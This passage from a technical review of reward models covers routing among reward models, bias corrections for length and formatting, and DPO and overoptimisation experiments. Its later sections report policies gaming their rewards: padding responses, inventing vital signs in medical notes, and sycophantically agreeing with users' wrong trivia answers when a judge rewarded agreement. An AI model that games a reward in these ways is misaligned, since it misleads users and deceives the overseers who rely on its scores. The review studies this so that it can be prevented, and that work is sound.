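2. A language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt with each response. The router combines the two encodings into one vector h, using their sum and their absolute difference so that the order of the responses makes no difference.
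3. The router learns a vector for each reward model, and the product of this vector with h predicts how reliable the model is on that pair. Training uses mainly pairs on which two reward models disagree.
4. During policy training, the router treats each reward model's vector as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on the value from step 3. For each new pair, it draws a random vector from every distribution and chooses the reward model with the highest product.
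5. The chosen model labels the pair, the policy trains on the label, and the router updates that model's distribution.

As with the linear head, each pair in the step 5 update adds a multiple of hhᵀ to the inverse covariance. The distribution for a reward model that the router has rarely chosen stays wide, so the router sometimes draws a high value from it and tries that model again. A penalty on uncertainty would instead make the router avoid such models.

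The table gives the results for policies trained with each method. The first three columns are win rates against the starting policy, and the last two are accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge. LASER is an earlier router that chooses one reward model for a whole batch of prompts.

| Source of the labels | Models run per pair | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
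|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 1 | 61.86% | 56.25% | 64.80% | 74.22% | 57.03% |
| Majority vote | 4 | 60.75% | 53.75% | 63.40% | 74.22% | 56.71% |
| Pairs weighted by agreement | 4 | 61.74% | 56.25% | 63.60% | 74.30% | 56.43% |
| Random choice | 1 | 58.39% | 52.50% | 61.20% | 73.46% | 56.07% |
| LASER | 1 | 60.50% | 51.25% | 62.40% | 74.00% | 56.35% |
| BayesianRouter without updates | 1 | 61.61% | 57.50% | 64.40% | 74.68% | 56.85% |
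| BayesianRouter | 1 | 63.23% | 58.75% | 66.20% | 75.66% | 57.39% |

GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best single model on every test except GSM8K, where a Skywork model reached 74.53%. The majority vote did worse than the best single model on all five tests. With four voters, two-two ties are possible, and three weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The agreement-weighted version is based on the method of Coste and co-authors but doesn't test it directly, because it gives disputed pairs less weight in the DPO loss instead of subtracting the variance from a score.

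BayesianRouter had the best result on all five tests, but by small margins. Its lead over the best single model amounts to two of the 80 questions in MT-Bench and 11 of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval lead is 1.4 points, less than the 1.7-point standard error of a win rate of about 62% on that test. Leading on every test is some evidence of a real advantage, but repeated training runs would show this more reliably.

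Wu and Lu attribute the gains to more accurate labels, and their measurements support this mainly for familiar data. They tested the router without its updates on pairs that at least one of the four models ranked correctly. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset used in its training, the router chose a model that gave the right label 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model and 83.2% for the vote. On RewardBench 2, which it had not seen, it reached 87.9%, compared with 87.7% for GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The updates during training raised this to 88.2%. In four of the five RewardBench 2 domains, one of the single models was more accurate than the router. In mathematics, for example, the Skywork model reached 90.1% and the router 86.8%. A developer who knows the domain of each prompt could therefore do about as well with a fixed rule that assigns one model to each domain.

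The updates may add little because the router has no correct labels to learn from during policy training. It treats a low DPO loss as a success, but the loss is also low when the policy already favours the response the reward model preferred. So the router can give a high rating to a reward model that shares the policy's faults. Wu and Lu acknowledge this risk, but argue that such a model's loss will rise as the policy changes and that good reward models give more consistent labels over time.

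The router has so far been tested only with DPO, which needs only a label for each pair. PPO or best-of-n would compare scores from different reward models, which are on different scales. Labels can also conflict if different models judge different pairs of responses to the same prompt, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. Using one reward model for all responses to a prompt avoids both problems within that prompt, but PPO would still need the models to be on a common scale across prompts.

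## Testing whether a correction carries over to other models, data and biases

Developers who read about a correction usually have a different reward model from the one in the paper. Researchers who claim that a correction generalises can mean either that the procedure works when repeated on another model (refitting) or that the numbers fitted on one model work unchanged on another (reuse). Reuse is less work, but it assumes that both models have the same bias and represent it in the same way.

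| Correction | What refitting repeats | What reuse carries over | What reuse requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | The choice of SAE units from paired answers | The list of units | Activations that the same SAEs can read |
| Length regression | The fitted curve of score against length | The curve | The same score scale and direction of bias |
| PEBS | The fit of each rater's slope and baseline | Those slopes and baselines | The same raters and score scale |

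A length correction can work when refitted to each reward model and still fail when reused on another model. *One Bias After Another* tested how often five reward models scored a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one, using a concise and a verbose version of the correct solution. An older model built on DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was verbose, while several newer models did worse. A regression refitted to each model could find either bias. But a curve fitted to the older model and reused on the newer ones would lower the scores of long answers, which the newer models already score too low.

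### A test for each claim

To test refitting, developers choose every setting in advance, such as the number of units to remove. They then repeat the fit on the new model and measure accuracy on responses they did not use for fitting. If they adjust the settings for each model until accuracy improves, they need another set of responses for the final measurement.

Researchers test whether a correction carries over to a new model, dataset or bias by applying it unchanged and comparing the result with both the uncorrected model and a refitted correction. The comparison with refitting shows how much accuracy they lose by reusing the old correction.

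Both tests need reward models that were not derived from the ones already used, because developers often build one reward model from another. The test responses should also come from different language models than the fitting data, since a correction can overfit to patterns in one model's writing. For a new attribute, developers refit the procedure, but they should also check how the original correction affects attributes it did not target.

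In Shinoda and colleagues' RewardBench results, for example, the length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 75.6% to 87.0% on pairs in which the better response has fewer paragraphs, and from 71.1% to 78.4% on pairs in which it has fewer exclamation marks. Shorter answers tend to have fewer of both. On GRM, which had little length bias on this benchmark, the same procedure lowered accuracy on the first set of pairs from 90.7% to 87.5%.

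Developers also need to check that the correction does no harm where the bias cannot affect the result, using pairs in which both responses have the attribute to the same degree, such as RM-Bench's Normal pairs for formatting. They should count how many right judgments become wrong and how many wrong ones become right. If a correction makes 60 right judgments wrong and 40 wrong ones right among 4,000 pairs, accuracy falls by half a point. The standard error is about a quarter of a point, so even this small loss may be real, though the standard error is larger if many pairs share a prompt.

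### Refitting SteerRM

SteerRM switches off SAE units that respond to formatting. Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained for Gemma. They again used 500 pairs of answers and switched off ten units.

| GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SteerRM | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% | 65.0% |
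| With SteerRM | 83.3% | 68.1% | 44.8% | 65.4% |

Normal accuracy hardly changed, so the edit passed the check for harm. The edit also moved both Easy and Hard accuracy about a fifth of the way to the Normal level. The procedure can therefore work outside the Llama family, though one model is too few to tell how often it will.

The results also depend on the fitting data. When Sun and colleagues replaced their synthetic pairs with 500 pairs from RM-Bench, seven of the ten selected units stayed the same. The gain in Hard accuracy on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points, and the overall gain from 1.2 to 2.0. But they also tested on RM-Bench, so this run doesn't show how well the correction works on new data. The selection uses no correctness labels, but it may have favoured units that suit this benchmark's formatting. *Patterning in Practice* compares the 13.2 points with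 its own Hard gain of 14.2, which came from retraining a different model. The 9.2-point gain from synthetic pairs is a fairer comparison.

### Refitting to other biases

Sun and colleagues also tried SteerRM on politeness. They took 200 plain-text pairs from RM-Bench's mathematics and code sections and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. They then used pairs of answers that differed only in politeness to choose new SAE units. The Skywork model's accuracy was 65.5% on the original pairs and 61.0% with the polite phrases. Removing the units raised it to 66.0%.

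These percentages correspond to 131, 122 and 132 correct judgments, so the recovery is a net gain of ten pairs. The strength of this evidence depends on how many judgments changed in each direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation if only ten changed and all became right, but the evidence would be weak if 30 became right and 20 became wrong.

The larger problem is that only wrong answers received the polite phrases, so a model that penalised politeness would do well on this test despite having a new bias. Developers who repeat the test should also add the phrases to only the correct answers, and to both answers. They should also measure the edited model on the original pairs, because the edit might have improved its accuracy for reasons unrelated to politeness.

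*One Bias After Another* includes a more complete test, using expressions of uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged one. They then estimated the direction associated with hedging in each model and removed it from the final features, which reduced the bias in all five.

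They also checked whether the models now simply preferred hedging. After the edit, a model still preferred direct answers to hedged ones on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but it preferred hedged answers where it ranked them wrongly. The same procedure worked poorly for sycophancy and for preferences for the writing style of particular language models, so a correction that works for one attribute may not work for another.

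### Refitting the regression

Huang and colleagues corrected for formatting by replacing length in their regression with the number of headers, lists and bold strings. Across the same 33 reward models, the average RewardBench score rose by 1.86 points with regression and 1.81 with local averaging.

Some of this gain may still come from length. Long answers tend to have more headers and lists, so a penalty on formatting also shifts a reward model towards short answers, which RewardBench favours. Measuring the gain on pairs of equally long answers would separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

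Correcting for length and formatting together gave an average gain of 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from correcting for length alone. The joint regression puts both attributes on a common scale and gives the most weight to responses that are close in both. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did no better because length and formatting are correlated, and because the distance measure treats them as equally important. The gain can also disappear on another benchmark, as it did on RM-Bench, where the length regression left FsfairX's overall accuracy unchanged.

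GPT-4 as a judge on AlpacaEval is a different kind of system, because it compares two answers and gives a probability p instead of scoring each one. Huang and colleagues converted this probability into a margin,

log(p / (1 − p))

and fitted the regression to the margin and the difference in length. Suppose the judge prefers an answer with a probability of 0.73, which is a margin of 1.0. If answers with the same length advantage have an average margin of 0.7, the corrected margin is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite margin, so developers have to cap them first.

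The corrected ranking of language models agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking did. The regression needs only the margins and lengths, while the length-controlled method also needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answered. But pooling 184 language models makes the independence assumption less likely to hold. If better models write longer answers, the regression removes some of their real advantage.

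### Reusing SAE units from another model

The evidence for reuse comes from a single experiment. Sun and colleagues took the units they had selected on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and switched them off in five other reward models of the same family. The table gives the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in points. The last column shows the overall change when they selected units on each model separately.

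| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Overall, own units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −11.2 | −1.1 | +14.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | −11.9 | −3.4 | +8.6 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −14.8 | −0.1 | +8.2 | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | −13.1 | −3.2 | +1.3 | −5.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 | −6.5 | +1.6 |
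| Average | −17.7 | −3.6 | +12.1 | −3.1 | +0.3 |

Sun and colleagues describe this as strong transfer between models. Hard accuracy rose on all five models, and on four of them it rose more than it did with the model's own units. But overall accuracy fell by about three points on average, and every model lost accuracy on Normal pairs, where a style preference should make little difference.

The problem is clearest in the Tulu model, whose Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, close to random guessing. If the edit had removed only a preference for formatting, Easy accuracy should have stopped falling near the original Normal level of 73.8%.

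Sun and colleagues think the models share the format signal but rely on it to different degrees. The units that mainly carry a formatting preference in the Skywork model may also carry information that the Tulu model uses to judge whether an answer is clear and well organised. Switching off these units would then remove both the preference and that information.

The second part of this explanation matters more, because heavier reliance on a pure format signal could explain why Hard accuracy rose so much on Tulu, but not why Easy accuracy fell so far below Normal. Switching off a signal removes its whole influence, however heavily the model relies on it. The ten-point loss on Normal pairs also suggests that the edit damaged the model's judgment of content.

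The edit may also have left other format signals out of balance. Suppose Markdown raises the activity of units a and b by 1 each, and the score is content + 3a − b. Formatting then adds 2 to the score. If developers switch off only a, formatting subtracts 1 instead. After the edit, the Tulu model was 8 points more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, which is consistent with a mild preference for plain text.

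The models' format signals also cannot be identical. SteerRM selects units by their response to Markdown, not by their effect on the score. If the Tulu and Skywork models responded to Markdown identically, it would have selected the same ten units on both, and both edits would have had the same effect on Tulu. But editing Tulu's own units lowered its Easy accuracy by only 5.5 points. Counting the selected units that each pair of models shares would show how similar their format signals are.

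Two of the five models are also closely related to the one that supplied the units. URM was fine-tuned from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and QRM was built from a later version of the same reward model. Average overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points for these two and by 4.6 points for the other three. This difference is consistent with reuse working better between related models, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

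There is little reason to take this risk with SteerRM, because selecting new units only requires running 1,000 existing answers through the model, with no preference labels. Reuse would be more valuable for a correction that needs more compute or labelled data to fit.

*Patterning in Practice* reduces bias by retraining with a calculated weight for each training pair. Weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B also reduced bias in the 2B and 27B versions, but worked only partly on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the weights apply to training pairs rather than to a model's internal units, developers can at least try them on a model with a different architecture.

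### PEBS across base models

PEBS fits a slope and a baseline for each person who rates responses. Raj refitted it for three reward models, built on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. PEBS reduced the error in all six combinations of model and dataset, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The gain was much smaller, at 1.21%, on OASST2, where each author had a separate map.

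Success with several reward models does not show much about the rewards themselves, since most of the gain on PRISM comes from people's baselines.

Results were much worse in another experiment, where Raj fine-tuned other language models to predict the coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 and treated the dataset's five rated qualities as five raters. As a control, he trained the same models to predict verbosity. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in predicted coherence compared with a shared map.

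| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20.0% | 41.8% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.2% | 42.5% |

A reduction of −171% means the error became 2.7 times as large. The error also grew by about 60% in two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, although Raj trained them with a more limited adapter. He had decided beforehand that a single reversal would limit the claim that PEBS transfers between model families.

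Raj concludes that the failures come from an interaction between coherence training and certain architectures, because the models trained on verbosity all improved. But the gains were nearly identical across four different models, at 42% to 43%, which suggests another explanation. A model that never learned to predict coherence probably supplies little information about it, so the correction may mostly replace its predictions with the average coherence rating. The gain would then depend on the ratings and hardly at all on the model.

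The models that failed gave predictions with little spread, with standard deviations of 0.23 for Llama and 0.32 for Yi, compared with 0.47 for Mistral. Raj does not claim that this caused the failures, but his formula for the uncertainty of a slope gives a plausible reason. Halving the spread of the scores quadruples the slope's variance. PEBS should shrink such uncertain slopes, but with only five "raters" it has little data for estimating how much their slopes really differ. Developers should check the spread of the scores before fitting separate slopes.

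### New conversations and new people

On PRISM, the gain also depends on which ratings Raj holds out. It was 8.58% when he held out ratings at random, but 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. The lower figure is a better guide to how a map will perform in a new conversation, because ratings within a conversation are probably similar. Correcting only the baselines gave 4.70% on this test. P-GenRM, which groups people by learned preferences and needs extra computation for each prediction, achieved 8.13%.

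PEBS does not help someone who has not yet rated anything, because that person gets the shared map. A map for the person's demographic group would not help much either. Raj compared the fitted slopes and baselines with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to the baselines, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

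The gain was stable across 34 subsets of the PRISM data, including demographic groups, so it does not come from one group alone. This comparison does not test whether a map fitted in one group works in another, because the people in every subset had maps fitted to their own ratings.

### Models and languages not yet tested

Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM only on 8B versions of Llama 3.1 and a 2B version of Gemma 2. Neither Shinoda and colleagues nor *One Bias After Another* edited a model larger than about eight billion parameters. The PEBS experiments included larger models, but they provide no evidence about editing activations.

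All three activation edits were also limited to reward models that output a number. In a generative reward model, an edit would change the written critique as well as the final judgment. Huang and colleagues tested a correction on GPT-4, but they adjusted its stated preference without changing the model's internals, and they corrected only for length.

The benchmarks for SteerRM and the regression are in English. A length curve fitted to English answers might be badly wrong for Chinese, which usually needs far fewer characters for the same content. If developers pooled the two languages in one regression, they could mistake a difference between the languages for an effect of length. In Japanese, much of the politeness is in the verb endings, so units selected from English phrases such as "glad to help" might miss it.

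## Testing the corrected rewards in policy training

Developers usually correct a reward model to get a better policy. A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts well how its scores will perform in best-of-n, but it predicts the results of training a policy on those scores much less reliably.

### Why a benchmark gain may not reach the policy

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. In the best-of-n test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

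One experiment used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 mostly brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so within this range a higher score made little difference.

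The exceptions were reward models that started from a different language model than the policy did, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or that were trained on different prompts. Policies trained with these reward models did much worse, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. A smaller KL penalty did not eliminate the difference.

A correction that raises a reward model's score from 60 to 63 could therefore improve best-of-n results and have no effect on PPO. The correction also can't change which language model the reward model's backbone came from. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They report only the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show how much a policy got worse if it was trained too long.

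Razin and co-authors (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that the spread of the scores matters as well as their order. Leaving out the KL penalty, policy training follows the gradient

average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. Each response pushes on the weights in proportion to the distance between its score and this average. If a reward model gives all of the policy's responses nearly the same score, the policy hardly moves, however accurate the order.

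For example, suppose one reward model scores four responses, from best to worst, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which puts all six pairs in the right order. Another scores them 3, 1, 2 and 0, which puts one pair in the wrong order. With the same training settings, the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best response 100 times as hard, so it may well produce the better policy in a fixed number of steps.

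Developers can fix a uniformly narrow spread by rescaling the scores and adjusting the learning rate. They should still measure the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt before and after a correction, because subtracting a bias removes one source of differences between responses. If the spread changes, corrected and uncorrected runs with the same β also differ in how much weight the rewards have relative to the KL penalty.

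### Evidence from personalised reward models

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for reward models fitted to individual people. They used these models' scores in reward-guided decoding, which does not change the policy's weights. At each step, this method takes the policy's most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

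They measured how often this combined score ranked a person's preferred response first, and compared the result with the accuracy of the reward model alone. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order) was between 0.08 and 0.31 on a dataset of summaries, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM.

They also had policies write titles for research abstracts and measured the word overlap between these titles and the researchers' own. The table gives the results for a policy with seven billion parameters.

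| Method | Reward model accuracy | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | | 45.5 |
| One reward model for everyone | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| GenARM (scores each token) | 83.9% | 45.2 |
| Retrieved examples of the person's choices in the prompt | | 48.9 |

A 19-point difference in reward model accuracy did not affect the titles. But several reward models gave almost identical overlap at every policy size, which suggests that their scores hardly influenced the choice of words. If so, the result reflects this decoding method more than the value of accuracy. The experiment also required the reward models to score unfinished responses, which most of them had not been trained to do.

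The shared reward model scored titles generated with its guidance above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, and GenARM did the same for its own guided titles 99.8% of the time. Yet GenARM's guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real titles than the unguided ones did. Developers should therefore never use a corrected reward model to evaluate a policy trained on it.

### DPO with corrected labels

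The main evidence on length corrections comes from two sets of DPO experiments. Both used existing responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, five for each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues labelled the pairs with FsfairX and with an eight-billion-parameter model, GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

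| Policy | Reward model | Before DPO | No correction | Fixed penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama | GRM-8B | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma | FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma | GRM-8B | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Regression raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, compared with uncorrected labels. The fixed penalty achieved most of this gain in three of the four cases. Regression also limited the growth in answer length. With labels from FsfairX, Gemma's answers became 55% longer after DPO when the labels were uncorrected and 18% longer when they were corrected.

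Every DPO run lowered the policy's average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but correcting the labels by regression made the drop smaller. With FsfairX, Llama's average fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after training on uncorrected labels and to 61.9 after training on corrected ones. With GRM-8B, Gemma's average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 on uncorrected labels and to 58.3 on corrected ones. For Llama, the fixed penalty did about as well as regression.

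Huang and colleagues did not report the plain win rate, but Shinoda and colleagues did when they repeated the experiment with FsfairX and the two-billion-parameter GRM. They compared the length corrections with their own method, CIRM, which holds selected neurons at their medians, and with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger reward model. LC stands for length-controlled.

| Reward model | Correction | Llama, LC | Llama, plain | Gemma, LC | Gemma, plain |
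|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 26.1% | 32.1% | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| GRM-2B | None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| GRM-2B | Fixed penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| GRM-2B | Regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| GRM-2B | CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 61.0% | 54.6% |
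| FsfairX | Regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| INF-70B | None | 40.6% | 49.6% | 59.0% | 61.5% |

Regression again raised the length-controlled win rate in every case, but by one to five points instead of seven to ten. With FsfairX, the plain win rate fell by 2.7 points for Llama and 7.2 for Gemma. FsfairX had preferred the longer response in 63% of the training pairs before the correction, but only 42% after it, so the corrected labels favoured the shorter response. This fits the earlier finding that a regression over pooled prompts can overcorrect among responses to the same prompt.

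CIRM raised the length-controlled rate in all four cases and the plain rate in three. The gains with FsfairX are hard to explain because CIRM left FsfairX's share of longer preferred responses unchanged at 63%. Some of the improvement is probably variation between runs. When Shinoda and colleagues left out only the 100 neurons associated with exclamation marks, Llama's length-controlled rate fell from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the rate without any correction. Leaving out the neurons for overlap with the prompt instead raised the rate from 39.5% to 40.0%. Confirming two-point differences in this experiment therefore requires repeated runs.

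Some of the corrections also affected other attributes. After training on GRM-2B's uncorrected labels, Gemma used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer on MT-Bench. The average was 0.66 with the fixed penalty, 0.62 with regression and 0.49 with CIRM. These differences are small and the test has only 80 questions, but developers should check for changes like these after correcting a single attribute.

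### The comparison with a 70B reward model

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that small reward models with CIRM produced policies comparable to those from the 70B model. The win rates support this for Llama. For Gemma, GRM-2B with CIRM matched the 70B model on the length-controlled win rate but was almost five points behind on the plain win rate.

CIRM explains only part of this result. Llama's plain win rate was 49.7% with uncorrected FsfairX labels and 49.6% with the 70B model's labels, although the 70B model was ten points more accurate on RewardBench. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that higher benchmark accuracy may do little to improve a policy, and it doesn't show that CIRM makes a small model judge as well as a large one.

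### Which win rate should decide

The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, so it detects padding better than the plain rate. But it is also especially favorable to length corrections, because both are based on the assumption that length has no value of its own. If longer answers contain information that users need, a correction can remove some of it while the length-controlled rate counts part of that loss as only a change in length.

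Judged by length-controlled win rate alone, the fixed penalty would be the best correction in all four comparisons by Shinoda and colleagues. On that measure it would also beat the 70B model, even for Llama with GRM-2B, where the penalty lowered the plain win rate by 7.3 points and made answers 20% shorter than before DPO.

Developers should not judge a correction by either the plain or the length-controlled win rate alone. The best evidence comes from tasks with an answer key and from people who choose between answers of similar length without knowing which policy produced them. If developers have only the two win rates, they can accept a correction that raises the length-controlled rate and leaves the plain rate about the same. If the plain rate falls, they should read a sample of the comparisons the new policy lost and check whether its answers leave out anything useful.

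### Overoptimisation

A policy can improve at the start of training and then get worse while its score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the small ones. The large model's score measured true quality. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

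best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n curve, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how soon the improvement ends. Quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a / b.

A correction can improve a but make b worse. In the table, the invented constants for best-of-n are a = 1 and b = 0.2 without a correction, and a = 1.2 and b = 0.3 with one.

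| d | KL divergence | Gain, uncorrected | Gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

In this example, the correction would do better than the uncorrected model in a test on the starting policy's responses, but worse in a long training run. The DPO experiments can't show whether this happens with real corrections, because they report one result for each policy rather than a curve. Developers who compare two reward models should measure true quality at several distances from the starting policy.

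### How a correction goes stale

Developers usually fit a correction to responses from the starting policy, but training changes what the policy writes. For example, a reward model might add 0.2 points per 1,000 characters for the first 2,000 characters and 0.5 per 1,000 after that, while the starting policy rarely writes more than 2,000 characters.

1. Developers fit a correction that subtracts 0.2 points per 1,000 characters. This is right for nearly all the responses they have.
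2. Training begins. Within the usual range, extra length earns nothing, so the policy has to improve in other ways.
3. The policy occasionally writes a padded response of 3,000 characters. The reward model adds 0.5 points for the last 1,000 and the correction subtracts 0.2, so the padding earns 0.3. With β = 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of such a response by exp(6), or about 400.
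4. Padded responses become common. The correction is now wrong for most of what the policy writes, although its accuracy on a fixed benchmark hasn't changed.
5. The meaning of length changes too. Long answers used to be more complete, but now many of them are padded. Even below 2,000 characters, the old correction may no longer fit.

The DPO experiments mostly avoided this problem because the reward model scored the responses once, before training. In online training, the policy can keep finding responses that the correction does not cover. The threshold on the frozen critic (see "Rescaling the scores") became too lenient for this reason.

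The simplest remedy is to refit the correction periodically on recent responses. For the length regression, this takes seconds and needs no labels. Developers should keep some earlier responses in the fitting data, or the policy may return to an error that the refitted correction no longer covers. They also need a separate measure of quality, because scores from before and after a refit are not comparable.

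### Labelling the responses that training will produce

Corrections that need labels take more work to refit, so it matters which responses people label. If one response in 1,000 contains an error that the reward model rewards, there is a 74% chance that 300 random responses from the starting policy will include no examples of it. Yet if the error scores half a point higher than a good response, the best policy at β = 0.05 produces it 96% of the time.

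Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling to choose which responses to label. They consider all the rewards that differ from the current one by a limited amount. For each response, they take the highest probability that any policy trained on one of these rewards would give it. They then scale these values to sum to 1, which gives a distribution called the envelope, and draw the responses to label from it.

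Take three possible responses and two plausible rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Policy trained on the first reward | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Policy trained on the second reward | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Highest probability after training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Envelope | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

A trained policy might produce B 80 times as often as the starting policy does, so labels on the starting policy's responses would rarely cover it. With the envelope, no response can become more than 1.7 times as common in a trained policy as it was in the labelled sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the largest such ratio the coverage factor C and prove that

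loss from training on the corrected reward ≤ C · V / (2β)

where V is the variance of the correction's remaining error on the labelled distribution. The loss is measured in true reward minus the KL penalty. The envelope gives the smallest possible worst-case C. The proof assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the current one, which the researchers say developers typically can't verify.

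Developers first train a trial policy on the current reward. They then sample its responses and randomly keep some of them, favouring those the policy is less likely to write. Labelling the responses without this step can miss some errors, because the policy concentrates on the errors that earn the most reward.

In the main experiment, the policy (Qwen3-4B) wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a language-model judge scored the notes for completeness. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and the policy was then trained by DPO using the revised judge. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference ratings in place of physicians.

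| | Before training | Labels on the starting policy's notes | Labels on envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Reference quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Both policies scored higher with the original judge, so its score didn't show which one was inventing measurements. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained policy.

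A controlled test on sycophancy gave similar results. Users stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement with them. The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. The correction replaced the judge's score only on labelled answers. A correction that generalised to other answers would probably have needed fewer labels with either method.

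Neither experiment used a frozen reward model that outputs a numerical score. With such a model, developers could use the envelope labels to refit the output layer. They would need to include the cost of the trial run when comparing this method with buying more labels.

### Updating the correction as the policy changes

R2M updates part of the reward model after every training step, without new labels. Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the length regression) freeze the backbone and train the output layer together with an added attention module, which takes the policy's activations for each response as input.

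1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the system saves the policy's final-layer activations.
2. The attention module uses the backbone's features to select information from these activations and produces a second feature vector.
3. The output layer scores a weighted average of the two vectors. At first, all the weight is on the original features, and it shifts gradually towards the new ones.
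4. The policy trains on the scores.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a new preference pair. The attention module and output layer train on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that encourages clearer differences between the scores.

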